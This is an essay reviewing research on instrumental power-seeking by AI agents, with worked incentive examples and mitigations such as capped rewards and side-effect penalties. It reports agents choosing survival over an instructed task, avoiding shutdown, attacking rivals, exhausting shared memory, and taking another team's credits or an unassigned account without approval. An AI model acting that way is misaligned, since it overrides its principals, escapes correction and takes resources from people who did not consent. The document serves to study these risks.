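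Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only goals that fit an agent's training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or continue to n states that it can keep revisiting. If the agent is far-sighted enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine such states.

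Their proof assumes that training picks one of these goals at random, which is close to what Thorstad disputes. It also assumes that the agent can't get back from the new situation to anything it met in training. The proof concerns shutdown rather than resources. Thorstad expects capable models trained on broad data to generalise better, and reports that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly. But a model's stated choice is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could even reinforce a bad goal, because an agent with such a goal may behave well while it expects supervisors to penalise misbehaviour.

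Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power helps with most goals, but doubts that it predicts much. We often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, a truck and a laboratory each let an agent do things that the other doesn't. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents that could gain nearly absolute power.

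### When a tool pays for itself

If we reward an agent for efficiency, we know part of its objective, so we can calculate its incentives instead of counting how many random goals favor acquiring resources. Suppose each job takes 10 actions, and a tool that takes 30 actions to obtain reduces this to 4. For n jobs, the agent needs 10n actions without the tool and 30 + 4n with it. These totals are equal at n = 5, so getting the tool saves actions only when there are more than 5 jobs.

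| Jobs | Actions without the tool | Actions with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 34 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 70 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 430 |

A step cost therefore discourages the agent from getting the tool when it has fewer than five jobs and encourages it when it has more. The size of the step cost doesn't change the break-even point, because it multiplies both totals, but it does matter if getting the tool carries a separate penalty. Suppose the agent loses 12 points because it has to take the tool from another team without permission. With 10 jobs, the tool saves 30 actions, so taking it raises the agent's score only if the step cost is more than 0.4 points. With 100 jobs, it saves 570 actions, and a step cost of just over 0.02 points is enough.

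A test made up of single jobs would miss this, because getting the tool always wastes 24 actions if the agent starts afresh each time. An agent that responds perfectly to its incentives will never get the tool in such a test, but it might do so on its first day of continuous work.

Rewarding speed through a discount factor can discourage agents from acquiring resources. Suppose the jobs never run out, each finished job earns one point, and a point loses 1% of its value for every action the agent waits. Getting the tool first is then worth 18.0 points, compared with 9.5 for working without it. If a point loses 5% per action instead, getting the tool is worth only 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 without it, so the agent never gets the tool, however many jobs remain.

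An agent may not know how much work is coming. Suppose there is an 80% chance of one job and a 20% chance of 50. Getting the tool immediately takes 73.2 actions on average, and never getting it takes 108. The agent does better to finish one job first and get the tool only if there are more, which takes 55.2. But if the chance that somebody else takes the tool in the meantime exceeds about 34%, getting it immediately takes fewer actions on average, even though the agent usually won't need it. Omohundro's point about acquiring resources early therefore applies most strongly when they are scarce or contested.

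### Using resources that nobody counts

An agent can also lower its measured effort by using more of a resource that the score doesn't count. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count thinking, for example, so an agent can make fewer moves by doing more computation. Other uncounted resources belong to people who might object to the agent using them.

Suppose an agent has to check 60 files for errors. It can check them itself, start 60 copies of itself or ask a colleague. In the table, each action costs 1 cent, each minute of computer time 2 cents and each minute of staff time 50 cents.

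| Method | Agent's own actions | Computer time | Staff time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the files itself | 60 | 60 min | 0 | $1.80 |
| Start 60 copies | 2 | 180 min | 0 | $3.62 |
| Ask a colleague | 1 | 0 | 30 min | $15.01 |

A score that counts only the agent's own actions ranks the methods in exactly the wrong order. This happens even if the agent doesn't value computers or staff, as long as it treats them as free.

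There is little direct evidence that rewarding efficiency encourages language models to acquire resources. The closest evidence comes from *The Missing Half* (2026), in which Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained eight small models to write code. They added background information to the prompts, for example that developers might abandon a model that performed poorly, and checked whether any of the code did harm, such as extending a time limit or using up all of a computer's processing power, disk space or memory. With background information alone, Llama-3.1-8B wrote harmful code in 74% of training runs, while Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, did so in 3%.

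But exhausting a computer's memory to stall other programs is sabotage, not a way to finish a job in fewer actions. These experiments rewarded models for passing tests, regardless of speed. The experiments show that some models will misuse shared resources during training, but they don't show that pressure to be efficient causes this.

### Language models that gather energy without instructions to survive

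Language models gathered resources in an experiment that gave them no goal. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures competing for food. Each agent saw only the nearby squares of a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and each food source provided 50. An agent died when its energy ran out. The instructions explained these rules and the available actions, but didn't tell the agent to survive.

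All eight models collected energy, and GPT-4.1 had nearly 3,000 units after 200 steps. But in a larger simulation with plenty of food, GPT-4.1-mini agents largely stopped moving once they had enough energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

Masumori and Ikegami then gave agents a task that conflicted with survival. Each agent had 20 steps to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. In one version the path was safe, and in the other it led through a poison zone. The instructions warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would "die soon".

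| Model | Followed the instruction, safe path | Followed the instruction, poison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that self-preservation can override a task. But the agents that entered the poison may not have reached the treasure. The three models that always followed the instruction averaged a progress score of 6.7 with poison in the way, compared with 12.7 to 14.0 on the safe path. If the agents that entered the poison died halfway, those that turned back gave up very little.

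It also doesn't follow from Omohundro's argument that an agent will abandon a task to stay alive. An agent that wants treasure, and values survival only as a means of getting it, should cross the poison if it can reach the treasure before it dies. An agent that gives up a reachable treasure to stay alive must value survival for some other reason, or act as if it does.

Imitation is one such reason. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned to favour survival from human writing, where it is a common theme. The prompts also encouraged a dramatic reading by using the words "die" and "kill" and asking each agent to describe its thoughts and feelings. In another test, two agents with little energy and no food nearby could share energy or attack. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% after the researchers added a sentence to tell it that it was a player in a simulation game.

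Masumori and Ikegami take this drop as evidence that the original attacks came from a real survival instinct. The drop is equally consistent with a model playing whatever role the prompt suggests. Judging by the percentages, each model seems to have had only about six trials. A better test would call energy "tokens" and death "removal", then vary whether having more tokens helps with an assigned task. An agent that gathers tokens only because they help with the task should stop when they no longer do.

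### Taking resources to finish a task

According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), many experiments on power-seeking measure whether a model resists shutdown. Those experiments reveal little about whether it acquires resources. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested for both. It gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget was running out, and the agent could take credits from another team without the approval that company policy required. In another, the agent could run a job from an account it had not been assigned, which had a larger computing allowance.

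The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took one. The researchers also changed one condition at a time, with 210 runs for each version.

| Change | Effect on the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked | +15.7 points |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 points |
| Policy vaguely worded | +4.8 points |
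| Success described as critical | 0.0 points |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 points |

The last row compares two versions in which the agent had permission and which differ only in whether the shortcut was useful. Agents took the shortcut much less often when it didn't help with the task, which supports the premise that they acquire things because those things help. They didn't seem to be hoarding, though. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and moved exactly 500. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished.

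The tasks were short, and none of the versions rewarded the agent for using fewer actions. Each run was like a single job in the tool example, which the agent could finish without the tool unless the researchers had blocked the official procedure. A closer test of efficiency would give some agents 3 jobs and others 10, then check whether only those with 10 get the tool.

Training that rewards success doesn't necessarily make a model more inclined to seek power. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. An AI judge scored the responses to 76 prompts about behaviour such as evading shutdown, hacking and running copies of oneself. The share of responses showing such behaviour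 rose from 25.0% at an earlier stage to 38.2% before reinforcement learning began. It peaked at 46.1% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end.

The fall counts against the simple prediction that more optimisation brings more power-seeking, but the test scored only what the model wrote. A second judge agreed with the first on 55% of the responses at the peak and 88% at the end. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off more answers from later versions if those versions reasoned at greater length. And a model gains little from acquiring resources when it trains on separate problems, just as the tool isn't worth getting for a single job.

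### Enough, and no more

One way to weaken the incentive is a reward that stops growing once the agent has enough. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used one for the foraging agents in ForageWorld. At each step, an agent received

0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

where sign is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. An agent with all four above 5 earns 0.5, whether its food level is 6 or 9. If one falls below 5, it still earns 0.3, although the researchers describe the reward as positive only when all four are high enough. Trained agents ate about once every 95 steps.

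Such a reward gives an agent no direct benefit from having more resources, but extra resources still protect it from running short. ForageWorld also gives reward at every step, so an agent that lives longer collects more reward and has a reason to keep a reserve.

An agent with a limited goal can still have a reason to hoard resources if it is uncertain of success. Suppose an agent earns 100 points if it has at least one working tool tomorrow, and each tool has a 10% chance of breaking overnight. One tool gives it a 90% chance of success, two give it 99%, and three give it 99.9%. If there is no penalty for acting, another tool always raises its expected score a little. Now suppose each action deducts 0.1 points and getting a tool takes 30 actions, for a total penalty of 3 points per tool. The second tool adds 9 points to the expected reward and is worth getting, but the third adds only 0.9,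 so the penalty gives the agent a reason to stop at two.

### Charging for resources and side effects

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* says that Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. An AI with only that goal would do best by doing nothing. A practical version would reward the agent for its work and penalize it for everything it uses, as in the last column of the file-checking table, and the agent would then check the files itself.

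That works only if the prices are about right and the list is complete. If the designer charged 5 cents a minute for staff time instead of 50, asking the colleague would cost $1.51 and become the cheapest method again. Computer time has a market price, but a colleague's patience or a neighbouring team's spare capacity usually doesn't.

A side-effect penalty is meant to cover what the designer forgot to list. The agent loses points for making its surroundings different from how they would have been if it had done nothing. The size of the penalty is hard to set, partly because the benefit of acquiring something grows with the amount of work. With a step cost of 0.1, taking the other team's tool would save the agent 3 points over 10 jobs and 57 points over 100. A penalty of 12 points therefore stops the agent from taking the tool for 10 jobs, but not for 100.

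A penalty of 60 would stop both, but it might also stop useful work, because finishing a job changes the surroundings too. A designer could instead penalise increases in power, as Turner and colleagues define it. This would penalise an agent for copying a password, which barely changes its surroundings but gives it many more options. But the designer would have to choose which possible goals to average over, and the penalty would also discourage the agent from getting tools that everyone would be happy for it to have.
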